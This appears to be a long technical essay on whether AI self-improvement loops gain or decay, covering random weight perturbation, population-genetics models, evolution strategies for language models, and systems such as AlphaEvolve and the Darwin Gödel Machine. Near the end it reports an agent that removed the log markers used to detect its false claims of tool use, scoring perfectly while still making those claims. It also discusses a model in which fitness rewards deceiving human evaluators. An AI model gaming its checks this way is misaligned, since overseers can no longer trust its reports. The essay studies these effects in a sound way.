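Ten points is a high threshold, especially for a model that already gets most questions right. Some of the copies that failed may have been slightly better than the original, but 64 questions are too few to detect a small gain reliably. The 20% is therefore the share of apparent winners that were clearly better on new questions, not an improvement rate.

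Gröger and colleagues think random noise can work because a pretrained model often already has the necessary ability and only needs a push in the right direction. They trained one fixed vector for each layer of the network and added it to the layer's activity for every question. Across 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as a standard fine-tuning method with about a hundred times as many trainable numbers. If so, noise would succeed when it happens to push the model in a similar direction. Consistent with this, the random search found experts more often for behaviours that still appeared when the researchers rotated or rescaled the trained vector. It found an expert in 17% of cases in the quarter most tolerant of these changes and in none in the least tolerant quarter.

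### How much of the general claim survives

The experiments weaken one premise of the general claim, namely that harmful changes outnumber helpful ones in any system that works well. Fisher's limit of one half assumes a single optimum and traits that all count equally, but either assumption may fail for a pretrained network. As Gan and Isola point out, pretraining averages over many tasks, so the weights may not be at the best setting for any one of them. This is especially likely if a test demands an unusual answer format. If every weight were a separate trait, adding noise to billions of them would have almost no chance of helping, so probably only a few directions of change matter much for a given task.

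Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on what the loop measures. If the only test is Countdown, a copy that gets better at Countdown and worse at chemistry is a success. If the loop keeps such copies, the model could lose other abilities without any drop in its score.

Voting uses random variation without a score, because agreement between the copies partly replaces the evaluator. But it doesn't produce a single better model to start the next round from, and each answer takes as much computation as 50 ordinary ones. Gan and Isola avoided both problems by training the original 3-billion-weight model on answers from the 50 best copies. The resulting model scored 84.3% on GSM8K, compared with 79.8% for the original and 87.1% for the vote.

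RandOpt also makes every copy by taking one random step from the original weights, never from an earlier copy, so its success is little evidence of what happens when random changes accumulate. Yoshihara and Hamade's best single copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 64.4% on GSM8K and 16.2% on Countdown, with about 3,000 candidate evaluations. Evolution strategies, which use the scores of many small random changes to choose each successive step, reached 73.1% and 35.7% with the same number of evaluations.

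## What happens when random changes accumulate

Unlike RandOpt, a self-improvement loop builds on its earlier changes, so small losses can add up. How fast they add up depends on which versions the loop copies and how much its changes reduce performance. The Price equation combines these two factors.

### The Price equation

George Price derived the formula for living things, but it holds for anything that leaves copies, including versions of a program. Let z be some property of a version, such as its accuracy, and let w be the number of copies it leaves for the next round. Let Δz be the average difference between those copies and the version they came from. From one round to the next, the average of z changes by

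Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

A bar or an E marks an average. The covariance term, Cov, gives the effect of selection and is positive if versions with a high z tend to leave more copies. The other term gives the effect of mutation. It is the average change in z between original and copy, weighted by how many copies each version leaves.

Suppose four versions of a model have accuracies of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, an average of 55%. A loop copies the best two twice each and drops the others, and random changes to the copies lower their accuracy by 3 points on average. The selection term is +10 and the mutation term is −3, so the new average is 62%. If the loop instead picks the two versions at random, the selection term may be positive or negative in any one round, but it averages zero over many rounds. Accuracy then falls by an average of 3 points a round for as long as the changes have the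 same average effect.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers the case where z is fitness, the expected number of copies a version leaves. The selection term then equals the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. Variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall without mutation (Fisher's fundamental theorem), but it can fall when there is mutation.

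### Breeding without selection

Biologists measure the mutation term in mutation-accumulation experiments. They start many separate lines from one ancestor and breed each line from a few randomly chosen parents every generation, often a single cell or one brother and sister. With so few parents, chance determines which mutations survive. If selection stopped completely, fitness would fall each generation by the number of new mutations times their average harm.

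For *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*, Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024) bred 55 lines of mice in this way for 21 generations. They also froze embryos from the same founding pair and revived them near the end as a control. Average litter size in the 55 lines rose by 13.5% during the experiment, probably because laboratory conditions improved, but it was 3.6% lower than in control mice bred at the same time. Without the control, the mutations would have looked beneficial. Chebib and colleagues estimate that litter size and the number of surviving young fell by about 0.2% per generation, with a margin of error that includes zero.

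Earlier experiments found fitness losses of about 0.1% per generation in nematode worms and at least 1% in fruit flies, though critics doubt that the fly experiments had a stable control. The loss almost disappeared in populations of just ten worms. Most of the harm apparently came from strongly damaging mutations, which even weak selection removes.

Higher mutation rates do more damage. In *Rapid Increase in frequency of gene copy-number variants during experimental evolution*, researchers suppressed a DNA-repair gene in worms. After 50 generations, five lines had between 0.43% and 13% as many offspring as their ancestors. Their fitness rose again after the researchers restored the gene and let the populations grow. Some species are also far more fragile than others. *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena* reports that all 20 single-cell lines of one pond microbe died out within 16 transfers,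 while a sister species lost only two lines.

The best comparison for a self-improvement loop is an experiment that varies selection while keeping mutations roughly constant. Grekov, Thöming and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of Pseudomonas aeruginosa toward higher fitness under standard laboratory conditions*, grew bacteria with a faulty DNA-repair system for 24 days, moving either one cell or 100 cells to fresh medium every 12 hours. The single-cell lines ended with an average of 146 mutations and grew more slowly at first than their ancestors, while the 100-cell lines had 123 mutations and grew faster. In *Salmonella*, however, neither treatment changed growth significantly, so accumulated mutations do not always cause measurable decay, even after about 1,000 generations.

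These experiments never remove selection entirely. A single bacterium has to grow into a colony before the next transfer, and faster-growing mutants make up more of that colony. *Selection in a growing colony biases results of mutation accumulation experiments* describes 22 lines of *E. coli* whose average growth rate fell, although ten grew faster than their ancestor after 40 transfers. Without this selection, the measured losses might have been larger.

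### Muller's ratchet

Selection can be accurate on average and still fail to stop the decay. The geneticist Hermann Muller considered a population of fixed size that reproduces asexually and acquires only harmful mutations. Individuals with fewer mutations leave more offspring on average, but the actual numbers vary by chance. At some point, everyone in the group with the fewest mutations may die without leaving a child free of new mutations. The population cannot recover that group, and its best remaining members carry more mutations than the ones it lost. Biologists call each such loss a click of Muller's ratchet.

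If each individual acquires u new harmful mutations on average and each mutation cuts fitness by a fraction h, the best group in a population of N has an average size of

N × e^(−u/h)

as *Muller's ratchet with overlapping generations* (2013) explains. With N = 10,000, u = 0.04 and h = 0.01, only about 183 individuals belong to the best group. Heinzel, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2026), in *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet*, simulated this case 1,000 times, and 942 of the populations lost their best group at least once within 2,000 generations. Their analysis suggests that clicks become rare once the size of the best group times h is much larger than one. Here that product is only 1.8. Halving the mutation rate would raise it to 13.5.

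A larger population delays the clicks but does not prevent them. *Muller's ratchet clicks in finite time* (2013) proves that a population of any finite size eventually loses its best group if all mutations are harmful. *The tournament ratchet's clicktime process, and metastability in a Moran model* (2025) studies a model where selection depends only on which of two individuals has fewer mutations, and the best group eventually dies out there too.

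In real populations, some mutations reverse or compensate for earlier damage, and in sexual species offspring can inherit the undamaged parts of both parents' genomes. A computer program has a simpler remedy, which is to save a copy of the best version.

### The error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen found another limit, which applies even to an infinite population. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (Wilke, 2005) describes it as a cap on how much information a genome can hold at a given mutation rate.

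The standard example has one best sequence of L characters, which leaves k times as many copies as any other sequence. Each character has a chance u of a copying error, so a copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L. The best sequence survives only if it leaves more than one perfect copy for each copy that a rival leaves, so k(1 − u)^L must exceed one. For small u, this limits the length to about

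L < ln(k)/u

If the best sequence leaves twice as many copies as any other (k = 2) and the error rate is 1% per character, selection can maintain a sequence of at most 69 characters. If the finished weasel phrase had the same advantage, and all other strings copied equally well, it would survive only at error rates below about 2.5% per character. Above that threshold, selection still favours the best sequence, but errors destroy it faster than selection can replace it.

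Wilke warns against treating the threshold as a universal law, because it depends on how fitness varies between sequences. He cites a proof that no threshold exists if some mutants cannot reproduce. *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* disputes this.

When mutation rates are high, a very fit design whose mutants are nearly all poor can lose to a less fit design whose mutants mostly still work. This effect is called survival of the flattest. Harris gives a formula for a population's average fitness on a fitness peak shaped like a bell curve. In 100 dimensions, if mutations in each dimension have a standard deviation one tenth of the peak's width, average fitness settles at 0.7% of the maximum. With the same mutations and a peak ten times as wide, it settles at 61%, so the wide peak would win even at half the height. Wilke knew of no experiment that clearly showed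 the effect in viruses, but Harris cites one from 2007.

### Selection with a noisy score

A loop's score adds its own noise. Suppose each round makes n altered copies, scores them and continues from the one with the highest score, discarding the old version. The true effects of the changes have mean −μ and standard deviation s. If true effects and scores follow bell curves, the winner's expected gain is

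i(n)·ρ·s − μ

where i(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between score and true effect. The winner's score lies i(n) standard deviations above the average on expectation, but only a fraction ρ of that lead reflects real quality. If ρ is zero, the loop loses μ per round, exactly as it would by choosing at random.

With n = 10, s = 1 and μ = 0.5, the loop improves only if ρ exceeds about 0.32, since i(10) is about 1.54. If the score is the true effect plus independent noise, the noise must have a standard deviation below about 2.9. Selection can therefore work even when the score's errors are nearly three times as large as the differences it has to detect. If the unit is a percentage point of accuracy and the model gets half its questions right, reducing the noise to 2.9 takes about 300 test questions per candidate.

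| Candidates per round | Correlation needed | Largest tolerable noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 6.4 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 1,000 takes 100 times as much testing and roughly doubles the tolerable noise. Spending the same effort on longer tests of the original 10 candidates would cut the noise to a tenth.

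These values of μ and s match Fisher's model with 100 traits and steps a tenth as long as the distance to the optimum. If the system covers half that distance with steps of the same length, μ doubles relative to s. The loop then needs a correlation of 0.65, and the tolerable noise drops to 1.2. When a quarter of the original distance remains, the best of ten candidates is on average worse than the version it replaces, even if the score is perfect. A loop that always replaces the old version therefore stops improving well short of the optimum, unless it shortens its steps or tests more candidates.

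### False acceptances

A loop can avoid this by keeping the old version unless a test favours the new one. The test will still make mistakes. Suppose it accepts 80% of the helpful changes (its power) and 5% of the others (its false positive rate). By most standards this is a good test. Its Youden's index, the difference between the two rates, is 0.75.

If 1% of changes help, 1,000 proposals include 10 helpful ones, and the test accepts 8 of them. It also accepts about 50 of the 990 others, so only 14% of the accepted changes are real improvements. If 20% of changes help, the same test accepts 160 helpful changes and 40 others, so 80% of the accepted changes are real improvements. The test has the same error rates in both cases, but in the first there are far more unhelpful changes for each helpful one.

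| Improvement rate | Real improvements among accepted changes | After a second test on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 20% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 7% | 55% | 95% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |

The 7% row uses the improvement rate that Ling and colleagues measured for random weight edits. In their loop, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on other questions, which is close to the 45% in the table. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the power and false positive rate of their test are unknown.

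Many falsely accepted changes have no effect, and a very damaging change is unlikely to pass. In the 1% case, with 8 real improvements and about 50 false ones, the system still improves overall if the average false acceptance lowers performance by less than about a sixth of what a real improvement adds. But as a system improves, helpful changes become rarer and smaller, and both trends make a fixed test less reliable.

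### Re-testing, fresh questions and rollback

Testing the accepted changes a second time requires few extra tests because few changes are accepted. With an improvement rate of 1%, it adds only about 6% to the number of tests and raises the share of accepted changes that are real improvements from 14% to 72%. However, a fifth of the real improvements that passed the first test fail the second. Alternatively, a stricter threshold can cut false positives from 5% to 0.1%. This takes about 2.5 times as many questions per test to avoid losing power, and makes 89% of the accepted changes real improvements.

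The second test needs new questions. Repeating the same ones averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but a change that happens to suit those questions will pass again. The best copies in the RandOpt experiments lost most of their advantage on new questions because their changes happened to suit the original ones.

*SGM* (2025), short for Statistical Gödel Machine, has a formal rule that the loop must fix a candidate before the confirming test begins, though it may use any earlier results to choose that candidate. The test can then, for example, give the old and new versions the same fresh questions and compare their scores on each one. If both versions get half the questions right but their scores differ on only 10% of them, this pairing needs a fifth as many questions as testing each version on a separate set. In *SGM*, adopting a change whose true gain is zero or negative counts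 as a false commitment.

Errors also add up over a long run. If a loop tests 100 useless changes at a 5% false positive rate, it has a 99% chance of accepting at least one. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a test that limits the chance of ever accepting a useless change, however long the loop runs. Each proposed edit gets a smaller share of a fixed error budget than the one before, and the loop rejects an edit when the evidence is unclear. The paper does not prove that the whole system is safe when the proposer can learn to exploit weaknesses in the test.

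Such strictness also blocks useful changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) instead allows some updates that cause an unacceptable loss, but limits their expected share of all accepted updates (the "false evolution rate"). This approach is better suited to loops that can undo a bad update than to loops in which a single bad update could do lasting damage.

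Undoing an update, or rollback, requires a saved copy and a test that can detect the loss. Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. If ten accepted changes each lower the score by 0.3 points, every one of those comparisons may miss the drop. Comparing the latest version with the one from ten rounds earlier means detecting a 3-point drop, which takes about a hundredth as many questions. The frozen mouse embryos provided the same kind of older baseline, and comparing against them also ruled out improved conditions as an explanation.

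### Evolutionary algorithms under noise

Computer scientists have proved how noise affects some very simple evolutionary algorithms. One of these, the (1+1) EA, keeps one string of L bits, flips a few at random and moves to the new string if it scores no worse. In LeadingOnes, a standard test problem, a string's score is the number of ones before the first zero. With probability p, noise flips a bit before scoring, so a string can get the wrong score.

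If the algorithm scores the old string again in every round, even rare noise can greatly slow the search. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) cites a proof that, for a string of L bits and a probability p that noise affects a score, the expected time is about L² multiplied by an exponential factor. The exponent grows in proportion to pL² until it reaches the order of L. For 1,000 bits, pL² is 100 when noise affects only one score in 10,000. A single wrong bit near the start can wipe out almost all of the old string's score, so that a much worse string replaces it.

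The paper's remedy is to keep the old string's first score until a new string replaces it. If each re-test overwrites the earlier score, an unlucky result can make the loop discard its best version. Re-testing helps when the loop averages the scores, because averaging reduces the noise. *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes* (2017) studies this kind of repeated sampling, in which averaging m scores with independent errors divides the standard deviation of the noise by √m. Keeping the first score also has a risk, because if that score was too high by luck, the loop can reject real improvements.

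Larger populations also help, and *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (2018) explains why. An algorithm with many parents removes only one of the lowest-scoring strings in each round, so a good string that gets one bad score is less likely to be removed. An algorithm with many offspring usually produces several exact copies of the current string, and at least one of them is likely to get a correct score. At the usual mutation rate, about 37% of offspring are exact copies. If a fifth of all scores are wrong, there is about a 0.1% chance that none of 20 offspring is a correctly scored copy.

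*Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) shows that an evolutionary algorithm with one parent and a moderate number of offspring can tolerate much more noise than the (1+1) EA, with no increase in running time. The result also holds if the algorithm discards the old parent after each generation. The proofs concern bit strings with a known optimum and particular kinds of noise, so the exact limits do not carry over to language models. A large population also does not protect against every kind of noise, since a simple algorithm with many parents still fails when the score has extreme random errors.

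### Systems that design their successors

In all these models, changes are random. But a language model that rewrites its own code proposes changes with some purpose, so the mutation term in the Price equation could be positive. Harris finds that fitness need not rise even then.

His model replaces random mutation with an endless tree of programs. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing particular successors, which may look nothing like their parent. People cannot control those probabilities, but they decide how much computing power each program's successors get, and this allocation is the program's fitness. In the simplest tree, every program designs exactly one successor. If each successor is worse than its parent, fitness falls in every generation, and selection cannot help because there is only one successor to choose.

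A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants reproduce. Suppose a program with fitness 2 designs successors that all have fitness 0.5, while another with fitness 1 designs exact copies of itself. The first has twice as many descendants as the second after one generation, the same number after two, and fewer from then on. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a program's line its lineage exponent, and proves that no descendant can have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor.

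Harris then looks for conditions that prevent decline. If every program has at least a probability η of designing a successor as fit as itself, the long-run geometric average of fitness cannot fall below η times the highest fitness that the tree can reach. If η is 10%, this guarantees an average of only a tenth of the maximum, and fitness can still rise and fall.

A stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which can only produce further copies of itself. If fitness has an upper limit, the population's average fitness then converges to the highest reachable value, even if most newly designed programs are worse than their parents. Locked copies keep good designs available, like saved versions in a loop with rollback, and these designs gradually receive more of the computing power. A locked program with 10% higher fitness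 than its rivals would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 48 generations.

The proof assumes an effectively infinite population, so chance can never eliminate a locked copy. In a finite population, locked copies could be lost by chance, as in Muller's ratchet, and the best versions would have to be stored separately. The model also leaves out communication between programs and the combination of code from different lineages. If fitness has no upper limit, locking no longer guarantees convergence, and useless programs can remain a large share of the population.

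Even when fitness converges, how good the result is depends on the rule that allocates computing power. Harris considers a fitness score that is the sum of real capability and success at deceiving human evaluators, with the two inherited independently. Under η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, both rise to their highest reachable levels. He suggests basing the allocation on well-defined computational tasks instead of human judgment. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, but programs could still score well without doing the task as intended.

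## Evolutionary search with a working evaluator

Most of the loops described so far keep the best variant and discard the rest, along with most of what the tests measured. But a variant that scores badly still shows which direction to avoid. Evolution strategies use this information by scoring many randomly altered copies of a system, discarding the copies, and moving the original by an average of the random changes, weighted toward those that scored better.

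### The evolution-strategies update

Let F(θ) be the score of a system with weights θ. Each copy has weights θ + σε, where ε contains one random number per weight, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the change. The method tries to raise the average score of such copies,

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

Because J averages the score, it varies smoothly even where F jumps, for example when a small change in the weights turns a wrong answer into a right one.

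Moving θ shifts the bell curve from which the copies come. Copies in the direction of the move become more likely, and copies on the other side become less likely. For a bell curve, the relative rate of this change is ε/σ, so the gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)ε]/σ

The formula contains only scores and noise, so a program can estimate the gradient without knowing how the system works inside. It draws N noise vectors, scores the N copies and changes the weights to

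θ + (α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N)

where α is the step size and Zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which copy i scored above or below the average copy. Subtracting the average does not alter the expected direction, because the noise averages zero, but it makes the estimate less erratic.

Suppose a model with two weights scores 50, and four copies change each weight by one unit up or down:

| Change to the two weights | Score | Score minus average |
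|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 48 | +5 |
| +1, −1 | 44 | +1 |
| −1, +1 | 42 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 38 | −5 |

All four copies are worse than the original, so a loop that keeps only improvements would reject them all. But multiplying each change by the number in the last column and averaging the results gives +3 for the first weight and +2 for the second. If each copy lost 7 points by moving too far, and this loss grows with the square of the distance, a shorter step in that direction, +0.3 and +0.2, raises the score to about 50.8.

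In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) applied the method to modern neural networks. The processors shared the seeds of their random number generators, so each could reconstruct the others' noise and they only had to exchange scores. With 1,440 processor cores, the system trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes, compared with 11 hours on a single 18-core machine. It was tested on 51 Atari games against A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method of the time, and did better on 23 and worse on 28. The two methods used about the same amount of computation, but evolution strategies needed about three times as much game play.

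Representation also mattered. In some Atari games, randomly altered networks tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen, so their scores carried little information. Normalising the signals inside the networks made their behaviour more varied and fixed the problem in most games.

Salimans and colleagues expected evolution strategies to do best on long tasks, because the method adds randomness only once per copy. Reinforcement learning usually adds randomness to every action, so the variance of its gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of actions. Answering a question can be a long task for a language model, since each token is an action and an answer can be thousands of tokens long.

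### Fine-tuning language models

Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with a few million weights, which made billions of weights look out of reach. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, nevertheless fine-tuned all the weights of models with up to 8 billion, using only 30 copies per step. Each copy always chose the most probable token, so that differences in score came only from the weights. On Countdown they reported these accuracies:

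| Model | Original | Best PPO or GRPO result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

All methods used the same number of scored training answers. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement-learning settings separately for each model but used the same evolution-strategies settings for all models, which should have favoured reinforcement learning.

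An independent team, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), got a different ranking in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They compared Qiu's code with another implementation of GRPO on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were 4 points or less, but with Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, GRPO reached 37.6% and evolution strategies 15.2%.

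The two teams' results differ mainly on GRPO. For that Llama model, their evolution strategies results are less than 2 points apart, while their GRPO results are 23 points apart. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, GRPO rose from 14.8% to 56.4% in the rerun, and evolution strategies only from 37.3% to 53.0%. Evolution strategies clearly improve language models, but the claim that they beat reinforcement learning depends on a weak GRPO baseline.

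### Progress when every copy is worse

Thirty random directions cannot map a space with billions of dimensions. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory as Qiu, investigated why so few are enough. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, and compared the 30 copies with the current model at every step. At first, many of the copies did better than the model. Partway through training, the share of copies that did better fell to about zero, yet the model kept improving, as in the example with two weights.

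This helps explain why Gan and Isola found so many useful random changes. Noise barely lowered the average score on these tasks before fine-tuning, but the same kind of noise lowered it consistently after 100 steps. Helpful random changes were therefore common around the model before it was tuned for the task and became rare as it improved, as Fisher's model predicts.

Dailey and colleagues tried smaller noise, which produced more copies that beat the current model, but training was much slower. Tiny changes in the weights flip individual answers erratically, and with small noise these flips hid the real differences between directions. They also tried following only the best of the 30 copies, scaling its change down to the length of a normal update. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average.

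Averaging over copies helps because it shrinks the sideways part of each update, which is the part at right angles to the true gradient. If the score changes linearly, the part along the gradient has an average length of α for any number of copies N, while the sideways part has a length of about α√(d/N) for d weights. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the sideways part is about 15,000 times as long as the part along the gradient. With a single copy, it would be more than five times as long as that.

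As in Fisher's model, the damage from sideways movement grows with the square of its length, so averaging over N copies cuts it to 1/N. Dailey and colleagues combine this with the other effects in one formula for the expected gain per step:

α|g|²/√(|g|² + σ²tr(Q²)/2 + τ²/σ²) − α²tr(Q)/2N

Here g is the gradient, τ is the size of the erratic variation in the scores, Q is a matrix describing how sharply the score curves downwards in each direction, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The last term is the damage from sideways movement. Once N is large enough to make this term small, further copies add little. In the Sudoku experiment, the gains levelled off at around 30 copies.

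The formula also gives the best noise size. Small noise makes τ²/σ² large and large noise increases the curvature term, so the best compromise is σ⁴ = 2τ²/tr(Q²). If the score curves equally in 100 directions and is flat in all others, the average copy at this noise size scores about 7τ below the current model, which is up to five standard deviations of the copies' scores. A population of 30 would therefore rarely contain an improvement, even at the best noise size.

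Flat directions keep the sideways movement from doing much damage. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) cites evidence that the curvature in fine-tuning is confined to relatively few dimensions. Fisher's model has no flat directions, so it would predict far more damage.

Some tasks may need even fewer than 30 copies. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models with only two copies per step on questions scored as right or wrong. Training failed when the scores were standardised, as is usual, but worked when they weren't. With two copies, standardising turns any difference between their scores into +1 and −1, so a lucky answer to one question has as much influence as a large real advantage.

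### Drift in the flat directions

A direction that is flat for one task may not be flat for another. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and also tested it on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy was close to its peak after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best level. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO.

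After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. Hoy, Wang and Pan found that this distance was within a few percent of the prediction for a random walk. The predicted squared distance after T steps is α²Td/N, so it grows with every step, even when the model has stopped learning. Selection on Countdown scores acts only on changes that affect those scores, and the other changes accumulate at random, as in a mutation-accumulation experiment.

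Large drift does not always cause forgetting, however. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also found that evolution strategies move models much farther than GRPO does, but without necessarily harming older abilities. They could ignore the smaller weight changes and keep most of the gain on the task. Abdi and colleagues measured forgetting in only one small model and on one older skill, so it is unclear how common forgetting is. Stopping at 200 steps or including the older skill in the score would have avoided much of the loss in their experiment.

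### Cheaper noise and larger populations

A larger population reduces drift but takes more computation. Randomly changing every weight in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix requires about 16.8 million random numbers for each copy. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes EGGROLL, a method that instead creates each change by multiplying a random column by a random row, which requires only 8,192 numbers. This lets graphics processors test many copies at once and makes training billion-weight models with large populations about a hundred times faster.

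Although each change now has a very restricted form, the average of thousands of them does not. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) reports that, if the score is approximately linear nearby, the shortcut increases the sampling variance of the update by only 0.098% for a matrix of this width. Kaya and Hashemi also removed the need to test each change in both directions. At equal training time, this significantly improved results in 11 of 14 fine-tuning experiments and made no significant difference in the other three.

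Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies to train a small language model from scratch, with up to 1,048,576 randomly varied copies of the model per step. The model's weights were 8-bit integers, which makes ordinary gradient training awkward. It reached a prediction error of 3.40 bits per character, against 3.58 for a conventional network trained with gradients on the same amount of data per step. The two networks had different designs, so the comparison does not isolate the training method. Evolution strategies also took about 180 times as much processor time, so few people would choose them when gradients are available.

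### Language models that propose code

Random edits to program code rarely improve it, but a language model can propose edits that at least make sense, so a larger share of them are improvements even before any are scored.

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in January 2024, used a language model to write short functions. A program ran and scored them, and the best ones went into later prompts as examples. One task was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, while the previous record was 496.

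The task suits evolutionary search unusually well because a computer can check exactly whether three points lie on a line and can score partial progress by the size of the set. FunSearch could therefore generate around a million programs and succeed even if nearly all of them were useless.

Google DeepMind followed it in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, which can edit whole programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that the user describes the problem and supplies a simple first program. The user also provides the evaluator, or "fitness function", as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls it. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

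1. Pick some of the better programs from a database and put them in a prompt.
2. Ask language models to propose edits.
3. Run and score the edited programs.
4. Add the top-ranked correct programs to the database.

If the search kept only the highest-scoring programs, its database would soon fill with near-identical ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. Island models let several groups of programs evolve separately. MAP-Elites sorts programs by properties such as length and complexity and keeps the best of each kind, so an unusual design can survive long enough to improve.

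AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. On 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. Google DeepMind's own ablations suggest that both the proposals and the selection mattered. On two problems, results got worse when the system always edited the first program instead of building on later ones, and when it used only a small language model.

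Teams that include the system's developers reported these figures, but outsiders can check a mathematical construction without trusting whoever found it. Claims about the search's performance are harder to check. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source alternative that, by its developers' own figures, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks and beat two other open systems on six of nine problems with equal budgets.

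Building the evaluator can take more work than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only when they saw the first results. The method depends on this human work, but comparisons of computing budgets leave it out.

### Programs that improve the improver

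AlphaEvolve improves other programs and leaves its own search procedure alone. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) applies the search to the search program. It starts with a simple "improver", a program that asks a language model for several better versions of some code and returns the one with the highest score. The improver then receives its own code as the input. If Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model and û is the score, then

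Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The score û measures how well an improver improves programs for other tasks. An edit that makes the improver look more sophisticated therefore raises û only if the improver then produces better programs. The language model's weights never change.

With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score rose over successive rounds on a test task of recovering a hidden pattern from noisy data. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it fell, although the evaluator was the same. The starting improver picks the best of the new versions without comparing it with the old one, so selection did not prevent the decline. The evaluator's source code, which was included in the prompt, also helped the model propose changes. Substantial improvements became less frequent when an English description replaced the code.

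In *Darwin Godel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent its own source code to modify and scored each new agent on programming tasks. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The newer system replaces the proof with a test (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). It archives every agent that still works and can edit code, including many that score below the current best, and selects agents from this archive to modify further.

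On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The developers reported this figure themselves, and they used the same benchmark to guide the search, so luck inflates the final score somewhat. The more promising agents each attempted about 200 tasks, which gives each score a sampling error of about 3.5 points. The best of 80 equally good agents would therefore score about 8 or 9 points too high by chance, far less than the 30-point gain.

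Zhang and colleagues also removed each main component in turn. Gains were smaller when every change had to start from the latest agent, since a bad modification could then block later progress. They were also smaller when the original agent wrote all the modifications, which is evidence that agents that became better at programming also became better at modifying agents.

The archive serves the same purpose as the locked copies in Harris's model, because a good design remains available whatever happens to its descendants. The agent cannot modify the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents, but it can still affect the information the evaluator uses. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. They detected false claims through markers in the agent's log. One modification removed the markers and earned a perfect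 score without stopping the false claims.

Later systems alter the rules themselves. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents also makes the modification procedure editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring the productivity of an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Harris's analysis supports this choice, since a high-scoring program can have poor successors.
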